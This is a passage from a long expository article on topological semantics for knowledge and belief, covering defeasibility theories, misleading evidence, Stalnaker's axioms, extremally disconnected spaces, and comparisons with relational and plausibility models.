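Lehrer and Paxson had used a different criterion. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"*, traces how they came to require that a defeater be something the person is completely justified in believing to be false. You have no views about Tom Grabit's mother, so her statement does not count as a defeater, but Lamb is justified in rejecting the truth "Linus does not own a Lamborghini", so it does count.

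The two criteria disagree about Loretta. Before she opens the letter, {x2} is dense as well as open, so she has a justification for believing that the letter reports no errors. On Lehrer and Paxson's criterion, what the letter really says is therefore a genuine defeater, and she does not know what she owes. On Klein's criterion she does know, and K gives the same result.

### Three weaker theories

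Excluding misleading evidence yields three weaker conditions for knowing P:

- The *weak stability theory* requires that P be true and that the agent believe P and continue to believe it after adding any non-misleading proposition.
- The *weak defeasibility theory* also requires some argument for P that the agent believes and continues to believe after any such addition.
- The *epistemic coherence theory* requires an argument for P that is consistent with every non-misleading proposition.

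Baltag and colleagues use an abstract model with worlds x0, x1 and x2 to show that weak stability is not sufficient for K. We can interpret it using Lamb's case if we assume that at most one student owns a Lamborghini. In the actual world x0, only the quiet student owns one. In x1 only Linus does, and in x2 nobody does. Lamb's pieces of evidence are X, O1 = {x1} ("Linus owns one") and O2 = {x1, x2} ("no student other than Linus owns one"). The proposition P = {x0, x1} is "at least one student owns one".

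Lamb believes P because {x1} is open, dense and included in P. She does not know P, since {x1} is her only argument for it and is false at x0. The non-misleading propositions at x0 are her three pieces of evidence, P itself, and {x0}. Adding a piece she already has changes nothing, and adding P leaves {x1} as a justification. If she adds {x0}, then {x0} and {x1} are both combined evidence, so {x1} is no longer dense. But their union P is now open and dense, so she still believes P, although {x1} no longer justifies it.

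Her belief therefore passes the weak stability test, although no argument she started with survives every addition. De Almeida and Fett use a similar distinction to answer an objection by John Turri. He argued that the truth about the quiet student restores Lamb's justification, so her belief wrongly counts as knowledge under the defeasibility theory. They reply, following Klein, that this truth creates a new justification instead of restoring the old one. The topological model makes the difference precise, since {x0, x1} becomes an open set only when Lamb adds the new evidence.

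### Why K matches two of the three theories

Baltag and colleagues prove that an agent knows P at x, in the sense of K, exactly when the weak defeasibility condition holds, and exactly when the epistemic coherence condition holds. They do this by showing that the three statements imply one another in a cycle.

1. *From K to weak defeasibility.* Suppose the agent knows P, so that some dense open set U inside P contains x. Add any non-misleading Q. U is still open, because adding evidence never removes open sets. The old combined evidence overlaps U because U was dense. Any new combined evidence is true, since Q is not misleading, so it shares the world x with U. U is therefore still a justification.
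2. *From weak defeasibility to epistemic coherence.* Suppose the agent still believes the argument U after adding Q. Then U is dense in the new topology. Since Q is now one of the open sets, U overlaps Q.
3. *From epistemic coherence to K.* Suppose the argument U is consistent with every non-misleading proposition. All the agent's old combined evidence is non-misleading, so U is dense. The proposition {x} is non-misleading too, since its intersection with any combined evidence is either {x}, which is true, or empty. So U overlaps {x}, which means that U contains x. U is then a true justification for P.

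"Proposition" has to mean "non-empty proposition" here, because no argument is consistent with the empty set, even though it produces no false evidence and so satisfies the definition of "non-misleading".

### The part played by the complete truth

The last step of the proof counts {x} as possible new evidence. This is the complete truth about the actual world, as far as the model distinguishes worlds, and no real informant could supply it. The result in Lamb's case depends entirely on {x0}, because the other four non-misleading propositions all contain x1 and so are consistent with her argument {x1}. Without {x0}, the epistemic coherence theory would imply that she knows P, and even that she knows that Linus owns a Lamborghini, which is false.

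The more natural defeater is the fact that Linus does not own a Lamborghini, which de Almeida and Fett call the most obvious defeater in the case. But this fact is the set {x0, x2}. Combined with Lamb's assumption that no other student owns a Lamborghini, it yields the false conclusion {x2}, so the formal definition classifies it as misleading. The theorem gives the right verdict on Lamb for a different reason than the one defeasibility theorists give.

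The proof can replace the complete truth {x} with its closure Cl({x}), which is often much weaker. Cl({x}) is the proposition that all the agent's actually false pieces of evidence are false. It is non-misleading because any combined evidence consistent with it contains no false piece, and so is true at x. For the same reason, any argument consistent with it is true at x, as the last step requires.

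In the earlier case, there are a thousand possible days and one witness, who says "day 1". If the correct day is day 700, the agent truly believes "not day 2" but does not know it. The proposition "the witness is wrong" defeats their justification, because it leaves 999 days open, including day 2. Someone could easily tell the agent this proposition.

When the agent has every open interval in [0,1] as evidence, however, there is no such shortcut. Every number other than the actual one lies in some false interval, so a full list of the false intervals singles out the actual number. In the earlier Gettier case, the value is 0 and the agent believes that it is not 1/n for any n. The only non-misleading proposition that can contradict their justification is "exactly 0", which no measurements can establish. If new evidence had to be an interval, the agent would already have it, so nothing could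 defeat the justification. The belief would then count as knowledge under the epistemic coherence theory, and the theorem would fail.

Whether this matters depends on which truths count as defeaters. Lehrer's imagined critic is omniscient and may state any truth, including "exactly 0". Other philosophers count evidence a person lacks as a defeater only if it is easily accessible, like a letter in a pile of unopened mail, or widely believed in the person's society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces both ideas to examples by Gilbert Harman. Someone who accepts either restriction cannot rely on the theorem, because the propositions its last step needs may be neither easily accessible nor widely believed.

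### Is "non-misleading" an independent notion?

The definition of misleading evidence is not circular, because it uses truth and the combination of evidence but not knowledge or justification. But it makes the step from K to weak defeasibility very easy, because if all new combined evidence must be true, it cannot contradict a true argument. The theorem therefore supports K only to the extent that the definition is plausible on other grounds.

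The barn case tests this definition. Let O1 be "this is a barn", let O2 be "if there are façades around here, this is one of them", and let O3 be "there are façades around here". Assume that without façades, whatever looks like a barn is one. The driver starts with O1 and O2, and O2 is false. The model has three possible worlds and is exactly the same as Loretta's. Under the definition, the façades are therefore misleading evidence, and the driver knows that this is a barn. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the façades as its main example of a defeater that does prevent knowledge, while Klein used the tax return as an example of one that does not. A definition that depends only on the sets of worlds cannot give both results.

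A defeasibility theorist would say that the façades *undercut* the driver's evidence by showing that looking is a poor way to recognise a barn here. Undercutting does not require the false conclusion that the building is a façade. Evidence addition has no direct counterpart to undercutting, because new evidence can defeat an argument only by contributing to combined evidence that contradicts it. If we treat the driver's evidence as a false generalisation about local barns, as before, the case is settled without applying the definition of "misleading".

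Many defeasibility theorists think the mark of a misleading defeater is that some further truth cancels its effect. The models also leave this out. If you learn both what Tom Grabit's mother said and that she is deluded, your original justification is as good as before. But suppose Loretta, after reading the letter, adds the true evidence {x1}, "the accountant made a slip". The set {x3} is still combined evidence and still contradicts O1, so adding more evidence can't make her believe O1 again. She would have to remove some evidence, or treat the new information as certain and discard x3.

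Richard Foley extended the tax case in a way that makes the two kinds of defeater harder to distinguish. Suppose that if Loretta had read the letter and telephoned the office, the accountant's supervisor and two colleagues would all have vouched for the accountant's accuracy. Some people then become less willing to say that she knows what she owes. De Almeida and Fett accept that intuitions differ here, writing that "one's genuine defeater may be another's misleading defeater", and regard this flexibility as a strength of the theory. The topological definition does not allow this flexibility once the evidence is fixed. The letter still yields the false combination {x3}, and it remains misleading however many colleagues would have vouched for the accountant.

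Whether evidence is misleading can also depend on how the agent came by the same arguments. Suppose one agent has the pieces {2} and {3}, while another has {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. Their evidence generates the same topology, so they have the same beliefs and knowledge. If the letter went out on day 5, a report of "day 2 or 3" is misleading for the first agent, to whom it is new, but not for the second, who already has it. K is more stable than this definition of misleading evidence because it depends only on the topology. It is therefore more natural to use K to explain which defeaters matter than to use the definition to justify K.

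## Stalnaker's axioms and other topological accounts of belief

Defeasibility theorists start with belief and look for conditions that turn it into knowledge. In *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006), Robert Stalnaker instead started with axioms for knowledge, added axioms that link knowledge to belief, and proved that together they allow only one definition of belief. Baltag and colleagues turned this definition into their first topological semantics for belief, which works only in an unusual class of spaces. Their later account, which uses dense open sets, satisfies the same axioms without that restriction.

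### Stalnaker's system

Stalnaker uses "belief" to mean subjective certainty. Bjorndahl and Özgün distinguish this from weaker kinds of belief with two examples. Someone can believe that Mary is in her office without being certain of it, whereas people who believe that nothing travels faster than light are usually certain. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2018) call this certainty *full belief* in *A Topological Approach to Full Belief*.

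For knowledge, Stalnaker assumes S4. He then adds five axioms:

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | BP → ¬B¬P | The agent does not believe both P and not-P |
| Positive introspection | BP → KBP | An agent who believes P knows that they do |
| Negative introspection | ¬BP → K¬BP | An agent who does not believe P knows that they do not |
| Knowledge implies belief | KP → BP | The agent believes whatever they know |
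| Full belief | BP → BKP | An agent who believes P believes that they know it |

The last axiom is the distinctive one. It fails for the person who merely thinks that Mary is probably in, since they do not think they know it. But being certain of P feels no different from knowing P.

Stalnaker derived from these axioms that BP is equivalent to ¬K¬KP. In other words, agents believe P exactly when, for all they know, they know P. The proof has two halves:

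- *From BP to ¬K¬KP.* Suppose the agent believes P. By full belief, they believe that they know P. By consistency, they do not believe that they do not know P. Since they believe whatever they know, they do not know this either.
- *From ¬K¬KP to BP.* Suppose the agent does not believe P. By negative introspection, they know that they do not believe it. Not believing P entails not knowing P, so they also know that they do not know P. So if they do not know this, they must believe P.

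Axiom .2 for knowledge also follows, by the same reasoning as in topological evidence models. An agent who believes P does not believe not-P, and so knows that they do not know not-P. Conversely, if we replace B with ¬K¬K, every axiom in the table becomes a theorem of S4.2. So S4.2 is exactly the logic of knowledge in this system, and belief obeys KD45.

The second half of the proof needs negative introspection. Without this axiom, B could even be K itself, because all the other axioms would still hold. Mormann shows in *Completeness and Doxastic Plurality for Topological Operators of Knowledge and Belief* (2024) that many belief operators fit a single knowledge operator when negative introspection is dropped, so agents could share a standard of knowledge and still have different standards of belief.

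Stalnaker's system cannot include negative introspection for knowledge (axiom 5). Suppose an agent does not know P. By axiom 5 they know that they do not know P, so they believe it, and by consistency they do not believe that they know P. So anyone who believes they know something does know it. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge* (2013), call this consequence Voorbraak's paradox and count the failure of axiom 5 in topological semantics as a point in its favour. By Stalnaker's full belief axiom, anyone who believes P also believes that they know it. With axiom 5 they would then know P, so there would be no false beliefs.

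### Belief as the closure of the interior

If K is the interior operator, then ¬K¬ is the closure operator, and Stalnaker's equivalence becomes BP = Cl(Int(P)). Baltag and colleagues proposed this semantics in 2013. The agent believes P at a world x if all their true evidence at x is compatible with their knowing P.

In most spaces, this definition allows an agent to have inconsistent beliefs without believing their conjunction. In the example of the letter that went out on one of five days, the evidence is Ada's "day 1 or 2", Ben's "day 2 or 3" and Cleo's "day 3 or 4". If the actual day is day 5, the only true evidence is X, which is compatible with everything. Day 5 is therefore in the closure of both open sets {2} and {3}, so the agent believes "day 2" and also believes "day 3". They do not believe the conjunction, because the closure of the empty set is empty.

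A space is *extremally disconnected* if the closure of every open set is open. The space in the letter example is not extremally disconnected, because the closure of {2} is {1, 2, 5} and the only open set containing day 5 is X. The real line is not either, because the closure of the open interval (69, 71) is [69, 71], which is not open.

The consistency axiom holds exactly in the extremally disconnected spaces. If the axiom holds, the closure of any open set U must be open. The agent believes U throughout Cl(U), and not-U throughout the closure of the complement of Cl(U). Consistency requires these two sets to be disjoint, so every world in Cl(U) has an open set around it that stays inside Cl(U).

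For the converse, suppose closures of open sets are open, and suppose that at some world x the agent believes both P and not-P. Then x is in both Cl(Int(P)) and Cl(Int(not-P)). Since Cl(Int(P)) is an open set containing x, it overlaps Int(not-P). Int(not-P) is therefore an open set containing a world in the closure of Int(P), so it also overlaps Int(P). This is impossible, because P and not-P have no world in common.

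The restriction to extremally disconnected spaces comes from Stalnaker's axioms themselves, not just from this way of interpreting them. Baltag and colleagues show this for any two operations K and B on the subsets of an arbitrary set of worlds. If the operations satisfy all the axioms, K is the interior operator of some extremally disconnected topology, and B maps each set to the closure of its interior. The S4 axioms for K are Kuratowski's four properties, so they make K an interior operator. Stalnaker's derivation then determines B, and the consistency of belief makes the space extremally disconnected.

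Gougeon's *Basing Belief on Quasi-Factive Evidence* (2023) explains what extremal disconnectedness has to do with evidence, which this result does not. He calls an open set U *quasi-factive* at x if x is in Cl(U). Such evidence may be false at x, but no true evidence at x contradicts it. Gougeon proves that a space is extremally disconnected exactly when no two pieces of evidence that are quasi-factive at the same point contradict each other. In the letter example, {2} and {3} are both quasi-factive on day 5, but they contradict each other.

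The first semantics therefore suits agents whose evidence never conflicts in this way. In the computer program example, any two reports of the form "does not stop before step n" can be true together. But conflicting evidence is common, and it was the main reason for introducing evidence models.

### Why updates need more

Even if an agent starts in an extremally disconnected space, learning for certain that some proposition is true may leave them in a space that is not extremally disconnected. The usual way to model this learning is an *update*, which deletes the worlds where the proposition is false and intersects every open set with the set of remaining worlds, giving a *subspace* of the original space.

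Baltag and colleagues give a four-world model that shows the problem. We can interpret it as a case in which one clerk says a parcel went by airmail and another says it was registered. The four worlds are "neither", "airmail only", "registered only" and "both". Every non-empty open set contains "both", so any two overlap, and the space is extremally disconnected. If both clerks are wrong, the agent believes that the parcel was registered airmail.

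The agent now learns that the post office offers no registered airmail, and deletes the world "both". The reports reduce to "airmail only" and "registered only", which contradict each other. The actual world is "neither", where no true evidence rules out either report. So the agent believes that the parcel went by airmail and also believes that it did not, although what they just learned is true.

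One solution, which Baltag and colleagues adopt in the same paper, is to require every subspace to be extremally disconnected. Such spaces are *hereditarily* extremally disconnected. Belief still obeys KD45 in them, but knowledge obeys the stronger logic S4.3, which adds the following axiom to S4:

K(KP → Q) ∨ K(KQ → P)

They argue that if an agent's knowledge must still satisfy S4.2 after every update, then its logic is S4.3, and that earlier defenders of S4.2 had not considered updates.

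Gougeon objects that the new axiom has no clear epistemic meaning and no independent justification. The parcel example suggests a more specific objection. At "neither", the axiom requires the agent to know that if they know it went by airmail, it was registered, or to know the converse. The agent knows neither conditional, because each clerk could be right without the other. So the axiom rules out an ordinary case in which two people report on independent matters and both are wrong.

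In return for the restriction, conditional belief in hereditarily extremally disconnected spaces satisfies a form of *rational monotonicity*, a principle from the standard theory of belief revision. An agent who believes P and does not believe that Q is false still believes P on the assumption that Q is true. The letter example violates this principle on the dense-open definition of belief, since the agent gives up "day 2 or 3" on the assumption of an odd day.

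The choice between S4.2 and S4.3 also affects the defeasibility theory, which says that knowledge is undefeated true belief. Stalnaker showed that his notion of knowledge coincides with undefeated true belief in relational models that rank worlds by plausibility on a single scale. These models validate S4.3, which he considered too strong, so he argued against the theory. Baltag and colleagues reply that the two notions also coincide in their topological models, where the logic of knowledge is only S4.2. Someone who prefers S4.2 therefore need not reject the theory.

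### The topology of dense open sets

Topological evidence models satisfy all of Stalnaker's axioms, whatever the evidence. This is consistent with the result that his axioms hold only in extremally disconnected spaces, because that result concerns the topology whose interior operator is K. Here K is the interior operator of a second topology, which consists of the empty set and the dense open sets of the evidential topology.

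These sets form a topology. X is open and dense, and a union of dense open sets is open and dense. So is the intersection of any two of them, by the lemma that implies justifications never conflict. The agent knows P at x if some dense open set contains x and lies inside P, that is, if x is in the interior of P in the new topology.

In the letter example, the new topology leaves out {2}, {3}, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which are the arguments that other evidence contradicts.

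Any two dense open sets overlap, so every non-empty open set of the new topology is dense in it. The closure of such a set is X, which is open, so the new topology is extremally disconnected even if the evidential topology is not. We can therefore apply the first semantics to it. If P includes a dense open set, the closure of the interior of P is X, and the agent believes P at every world. Otherwise the interior of P is empty, and the agent believes P at no world. This is the definition of belief as having a justification, so the later account is the earlier one applied to a different topology. *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* describes belief in these models as the "soft possibility" of knowledge, in line with Stalnaker's equivalence.

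The new topology also gives the agent consistent beliefs in the parcel example. After the update, the agent has evidence for "airmail only" and for "registered only". A dense open set must contain both of these worlds, so the agent believes only that exactly one of the clerks was right. This belief is false at "neither".

The agent must intersect the evidence with what they have learned before selecting the dense sets. Every non-empty open set was dense before the update, so selecting first would leave {airmail only} and {registered only} among the open sets, and the contradictory beliefs would return.

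### Belief as truth at all other nearby worlds

Christopher Steinsvold proposed a topological semantics for belief before Baltag and colleagues. On his account, the agent believes P at a world x if some open set around x lies inside P, except possibly for x itself. The agent needs true evidence, but P may be false at x.

As a strange consequence, at every world x the agent believes the false proposition that x is not the actual world. For example, a person who is exactly 70 inches tall believes that they are not, because that is true at every other height. If {x} is open, the agent believes everything at x, since {x} contains no other worlds. The agent's beliefs are therefore consistent only if no single world forms an open set, and an agent with consistent beliefs can never believe the complete truth. In *Topological Models of Belief Logics*, Steinsvold treats this as a discovery about rational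 belief and asks why our beliefs can never be complete.

Steinsvold obtains KD45 by also requiring that the limit points of any set form an open set. A world is a limit point of a set if every open set containing that world also contains some other member of the set. In these spaces, all of Stalnaker's axioms hold when knowledge is interpreted as interior. Stalnaker's derivation then applies, so belief in Steinsvold's sense must be the closure of the interior. His semantics therefore agrees with the first semantics of Baltag and colleagues wherever it gives KD45, but theirs also covers extremally disconnected spaces that his conditions exclude.

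Baltag and colleagues make two main objections to Steinsvold. One is that his agents have a false belief at every world. This can also happen on the dense-open account, but there it depends on the evidence. If every open interval of heights is a piece of evidence, the agent believes of each height that it is not the actual one, and one of these beliefs is false. In the letter example, by contrast, all of the agent's beliefs are true if the letter went out on day 2. In Steinsvold's semantics, no choice of evidence can prevent the false belief.

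The other objection is that Steinsvold equates knowledge with true belief, which rules out Gettier cases. *On the Gettier Problem for Topological Logic of Knowledge and Belief* points out that the closure-interior semantics has the same defect in some extremally disconnected spaces. The simplest example has one witness and two worlds, one where the witness is right and one where the witness is wrong, and every true belief in it is knowledge.

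In richer spaces, the closure-interior semantics allows Gettier cases. Before the update, the agent with the parcel believes "both", and therefore also "both or neither". If both clerks are wrong, the latter belief is true, but the agent has no true evidence for it and does not know it. The closure-interior semantics therefore separates knowledge from true belief in some models, whereas Steinsvold's semantics never does.

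### Evidence that seems true

Gougeon accepts conflicting evidence but keeps the interior operator for knowledge. In the interior semantics, an agent has only true evidence. He proposes instead that the agent has all the quasi-factive evidence at each world, and he still defines belief in terms of strengthening evidence. The agent believes P at x if they can strengthen every piece of quasi-factive evidence at x to quasi-factive evidence that supports P.

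Gougeon proves that this amounts to BP = Int(Cl(Int(P))). Baltag and colleagues had already proposed this formula as a way to extend the first semantics to all spaces, but it lacked an intuitive reading. The letter example shows how the three definitions differ:

| Actual day | Closure of interior | Interior of closure of interior | Dense open sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Day 2 | Day 2 | Day 2 or 3 |
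| 3 or 4 | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 2 or 3 |
| 5 | Day 2, and also day 3 | Day 2 or 3 | Day 2 or 3 |

On day 5, Gougeon's agent avoids the contradiction. But on day 1 the agent believes "day 2", although Cleo's statement rules that day out. This is because Ada's statement is true on day 1 and contradicts Cleo's, so Cleo's is not quasi-factive and the agent disregards it. On day 4 the agent disregards Ada's statement instead, and in both cases the agent has no reason within the story to trust one witness over the other.

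The definition makes more sense if true evidence has some recognisable mark. In one of Gougeon's examples, David looks at two clocks. A working clock makes a typical noise, but he assumes that a silent one works too. If at least one clock works, he knows the time, even if the other shows a different one. If both have stopped and show the same time, he believes it is that time but does not know it, even if it happens to be right. If they have stopped and show different times, he has no belief about the time. The noise explains why David can trust the right clock, but the witnesses have no comparable mark. In their case, it is more realistic to take beliefs to be the same at every world.

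Gougeon keeps full belief and the principle that knowledge implies belief, but drops negative introspection. When both clocks have stopped at different times, David has no belief about the time but does not know that he has none. In the model, ticking is evidence that a clock works, but silence is not evidence that it has stopped, so David cannot rule out that one clock works and that he knows the time. Gougeon replaces negative introspection with the weaker axiom ¬BP → ¬B¬K¬BP, which means that agents who do not believe P do not believe that they fail to know that they lack this belief. He also strengthens consistency to BP → K¬B¬P, which lets him derive positive introspection.

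He thinks negative introspection has to fail if conflicting evidence is allowed, but topological evidence models allow conflicting evidence and still satisfy the axiom. The axiom fails because Gougeon's agents have different evidence at different worlds and cannot always tell which evidence they have. This assumption may be right for some agents, but it is less convincing for David, who would normally notice that he has no idea what time it is.

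### Evidence in hand and evidence out there

Bjorndahl and Özgün think that Stalnaker's axioms seem plausible together only because "know" shifts its meaning between them. If knowing P means having evidence that entails P, then knowledge plausibly implies belief, but the full belief axiom looks doubtful, since people can be certain of something without being certain that their present evidence guarantees it. If knowing P means only that such evidence exists, then the full belief axiom is sensible, but knowledge no longer implies belief, since evidence that nobody has found does not make anyone believe P.

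They therefore use two operators. K stands for knowledge based on evidence the agent already has, and obeys S5 because they assume that agents are fully aware of this evidence and of what it entails. □ stands for what the agent could come to know, and obeys S4. As Voorbraak's paradox shows, S5 knowledge and full belief would together turn every belief into knowledge, so Bjorndahl and Özgün replace full belief with *responsible belief*, BP → B□P, which means that agents who are certain of P are certain that evidence for it exists. They keep positive introspection and the principle that knowledge implies belief, and they assume that agents believe the consequences of their beliefs. Consistency and negative introspection follow from their full system.

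To define belief, they need two further principles:

- *Weak factivity*, BP → ◇P: what the agent believes is compatible with all true evidence, including evidence they have not found.
- *Confident belief*, B(□P ∨ □¬□P): the agent is certain that P is either knowable or knowably unknowable.

The second principle rules out borderline cases, such as "shorter than 72 inches" for a person who is exactly 72 inches tall.

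From these principles, Bjorndahl and Özgün derive that BP is equivalent to K◇□P. If the agent believes P, they believe □P by responsible belief, so ◇□P is true by weak factivity. Since they know what they believe, they also know ◇□P. For the converse, suppose the agent knows ◇□P, meaning that no evidence rules out that P is knowable. By confident belief, they believe that P is either knowable or knowably unknowable. They know that the second is false, so they believe that P is knowable, and hence believe P.

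In Bjorndahl and Özgün's models, the agent's current evidence is an open set U containing the actual world, and the agent believes P if the interior of P is dense in U. This condition is essentially the one for justified belief in topological evidence models, although the open sets now include evidence that nobody has collected. Bjorndahl and Özgün find this agreement striking.

However, the change in what counts as evidence makes weak factivity very demanding. Suppose the letter has a legible postmark that the agent has not seen. Each single day is then an open set, because the postmark could establish it. It follows that every set is both open and closed, so the agent believes only what their evidence in hand entails. They cannot wrongly believe "day 2 or 3" if the postmark would show day 5. Most everyday mistakes are of this kind, because someone could discover them. Topological evidence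 models allow this mistake, because an unseen postmark does not count as evidence in them.

Bjorndahl and Özgün also develop weaker systems that do not require both extra principles. In the basic system, the agent's conjecture about the world is represented by a second open set V inside U. The agent believes whatever is true throughout V, which need not contain the actual world. The agent with the unseen postmark can now conjecture {2, 3} and be wrong. Belief is no longer definable from knowledge and knowability, because the same evidence in hand allows different conjectures. Weak factivity holds again if V must be dense in U.

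Confident belief needs a different change. If every interval of heights is available, the agent confidently believes of each height in V that it is not theirs, and no non-empty V satisfies all these beliefs. Bjorndahl and Özgün therefore let the agent believe P if the exceptions to P within V form a nowhere dense set. When V equals U, this is equivalent to their original definition.

### Is belief a kind of certainty?

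Stalnaker's conception has a good deal in its favour. It explains why people who are mistaken also think that they know, as with the traveller who trusts the faulty departure board. It also yields the standard logic of belief from principles about knowledge, which suits philosophers such as Timothy Williamson who think that knowledge comes first. (Williamson would not accept the whole system, though, because he denies that people who know something always know that they know it.)

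The equivalence BP ↔ ¬K¬KP is hard to apply to ordinary people. Someone who has never wondered whether the number of trees in a park is even does not know that it is, and may not know that they don't know. The equivalence would then imply that they are certain the number is even. Stalnaker avoids this by assuming that agents always know what they do not believe, so his account applies only to people who have considered every question.

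"Certainty" is also a strong word for belief in topological evidence models. An agent who has heard only Ada believes "day 1 or 2" and believes that they know it. But the agent also knows infallibly that the other three days are still among the possible worlds. Someone who is certain in the usual sense would hardly admit that they have not ruled out being wrong. The agent is more like a person who has read a timetable and says they know when the train leaves, while granting that timetables are sometimes wrong. This person has full belief, because full belief requires only that they believe they know, and K is knowledge in the everyday, defeasible sense.

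## How topological models compare with relational models

In every topological evidence model, knowledge obeys S4.2 and belief obeys KD45. Both logics already had relational models, and in a finite model, a suitable accessibility relation gives the same knowledge and beliefs as the topology. The two kinds of model differ more when there are infinitely many worlds or the agent's evidence changes.

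### Preorders and topologies

A *preorder* is an accessibility relation that is reflexive and transitive, as S4 requires. It yields a topology whose open sets are the *upward-closed* sets, meaning those that contain every world accessible from any of their members.

In this topology, □ means the same as it does in the relational model. The set R(x) of worlds accessible from x contains x because the relation is reflexive, and it is upward-closed, and so open, because the relation is transitive. It is the smallest open set containing x, since every other one includes it. Some open set containing x therefore lies inside P exactly when R(x) does, that is, when P is true at every world accessible from x.

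The traveller with the faulty departure board is an example. Under the relation for knowledge, o and l had access to {o, l}, and c had access to all three worlds. The upward-closed sets are the empty set, {o, l} and X. These sets form the evidential topology of an agent with one non-trivial piece of evidence, "the train is running".

Conversely, every topology yields a preorder, called its *specialisation preorder*. World y is accessible from x if every open set that contains x also contains y. An agent at x then has no true evidence that rules out y.

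If we turn a preorder into a topology and back, we recover the same preorder. Turning a topology into a preorder and back may add open sets, because upward-closed sets are closed under arbitrary intersections, while a topology only has to be closed under finite intersections. A space whose open sets are closed under arbitrary intersections is an *Alexandroff space*, and only these spaces are unchanged by the conversion. Preorders and Alexandroff spaces therefore correspond one to one. Every finite space is Alexandroff, since it has only finitely many open sets.

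The real line is not Alexandroff. For any two different heights, some open interval contains the first but not the second, so in the specialization preorder each height is related only to itself. If we turn this preorder back into a topology, every set is open, so the agent has evidence for every truth. Sedlár describes the preorder as representing all information and the topology as representing only observable information.

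### The accessibility relation for K

In a finite model, the worlds accessible from x for □ are those in the smallest open set containing x. For K, they are those in the smallest *dense* open set containing x.

A non-empty open set is *minimal* if no smaller non-empty open set lies inside it. Let D be the union of all the minimal open sets. A dense open set U overlaps each minimal set M. Their intersection is a non-empty open subset of M, so it equals M, and U therefore includes all of D. Conversely, in a finite space any set that includes D is dense, because every non-empty open set includes a minimal one.

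The smallest dense open set around x therefore consists of D and the smallest open set around x. The agent knows P at x exactly when P is true at all of these worlds, and believes P exactly when P is true throughout D. In the letter example, the minimal sets are {2} and {3}, so D = {2, 3}:

| Actual day | Accessible for □ | Accessible for K | Accessible for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
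| 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | All five days | All five days | 2, 3 |

On day 1, Ada's true statement rules out day 3, but day 3 is still accessible for K because Ben's and Cleo's statements together support it.

### Why the logics are exactly S4.2 and KD45

Every theorem of the logic S4.2 holds for K in all topological evidence models, because the axioms do. Baltag and colleagues use relational models to prove the converse, that every formula for K that holds in all topological evidence models is a theorem of S4.2.

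The starting point is the known result that any formula S4.2 does not prove is false at some world in a model with a *cofinal* preorder. A preorder is cofinal if there is a set C of worlds such that every world in C is accessible from every world, and only worlds in C are accessible from worlds in C. The relation for K in the table is an example, with C = {2, 3}.

The upward-closed sets of this preorder form a topology. Every non-empty open set includes C, so any two of them overlap, which makes each of them dense. The density requirement therefore makes no difference, and K coincides with □, which means the same as it does in the relational model. The formula is therefore also false in a topological model.

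The proof for belief uses even simpler models called *pins*. A pin consists of a non-empty set C and one world outside it, and every world can access exactly the worlds in C. KD45 proves every formula that is true throughout all pins. The open sets of the corresponding topology are the empty set, C and the set X of all worlds. Of these, C and X are dense, so the agent believes P exactly when P is true throughout C, as in the relational model.

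In the faulty board example, the belief relation is a pin, with C = {o, l} and c as the world outside C. A pin represents an agent whose only non-trivial piece of evidence, C, is false at exactly one world. Such agents are enough to refute every formula KD45 does not prove.

These proofs don't use conflicting evidence. In the topology of a cofinal preorder, every non-empty open set contains all the worlds of C, so all the agent's evidence can be true together. The general laws of K and B are therefore the same whether or not the agent's evidence conflicts.

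### Evidence and plausibility

Relational models of belief often rank worlds by plausibility. In a *plausibility model*, a preorder specifies which worlds are at least as plausible as others, and the agent believes what is true in all the most plausible worlds.

Evidence provides such a ranking. Van Benthem and colleagues count v as at least as plausible as w if every piece of evidence true at w is also true at v. This is the specialisation preorder of the evidential topology. In the letter example, day 2 is more plausible than day 1, because Ada's statement is true on both days and Ben's is true only on day 2. Similarly, day 3 is more plausible than day 4, and all the other days are more plausible than day 5. Days 2 and 3 are the most plausible, so the agent believes "day 2 or 3", as before.

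Many plausibility models rank all worlds on a single scale. The ranking in the letter example does not, because neither day 2 nor day 3 is at least as plausible as the other. Baltag, Fiutek and Smets point out that, in general, evidence models correspond to *partial* plausibility models, in which some worlds may be incomparable. If all worlds are ranked on a single scale, one of any two open sets includes the other, so two pieces of evidence can never conflict. Every non-empty open set is then dense, so having true evidence for a proposition is the same as knowing it.

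Van Benthem and Pacuit object that plausibility models "identify too much", because these models do not distinguish belief from the agent's best evidence taken together. Suppose we replace Ben with a second agent who has heard one witness say "day 2" and another say "day 3". The pieces of evidence are now {1, 2}, {2}, {3}, {3, 4} and X. They generate the same ten open sets as before, and so the same ranking, beliefs and knowledge.

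Suppose both agents learn that Cleo was never near the post office, and discard her statement. The first agent is left with Ada's "day 1 or 2" and Ben's "day 2 or 3", and concludes "day 2". The second has one witness for day 2 and another for day 3, and so still believes only "day 2 or 3". The ranking does not determine what an agent will believe after giving up evidence, because it does not record which pieces of evidence produced it. The topology does not record this either, which is why evidence models also list the pieces.

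In infinite models, the ranking can give the agent too many beliefs. In the program example with the extra world *never* and only lower bounds as evidence, every report is true at *never*, so *never* is the most plausible world. An agent who relies on the ranking therefore believes that the program never stops, but the topological agent does not. They differ because deriving the ranking from the topology in effect combines infinitely many reports.

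The ranking can also give too few beliefs. If the agent has every open interval in [0,1] as evidence, no number is more plausible than any other, so all of them are most plausible and the agent believes only the trivial proposition X. Under the topological definition, the agent also believes many other propositions, such as that the number is not exactly 1/2.

If the program is certain to stop, there is no world *never*, and later steps are always more plausible than earlier ones. No step is then the most plausible, so an agent who believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds believes everything. Under a better definition for such cases, the agent believes P when, for every world, there is a world at least as plausible where P is true and remains true in all worlds at least as plausible as that one. This is the formula [∀]◇□P with □ and ◇ read relationally. It agrees with topological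 belief in every Alexandroff space, including the one in this example.

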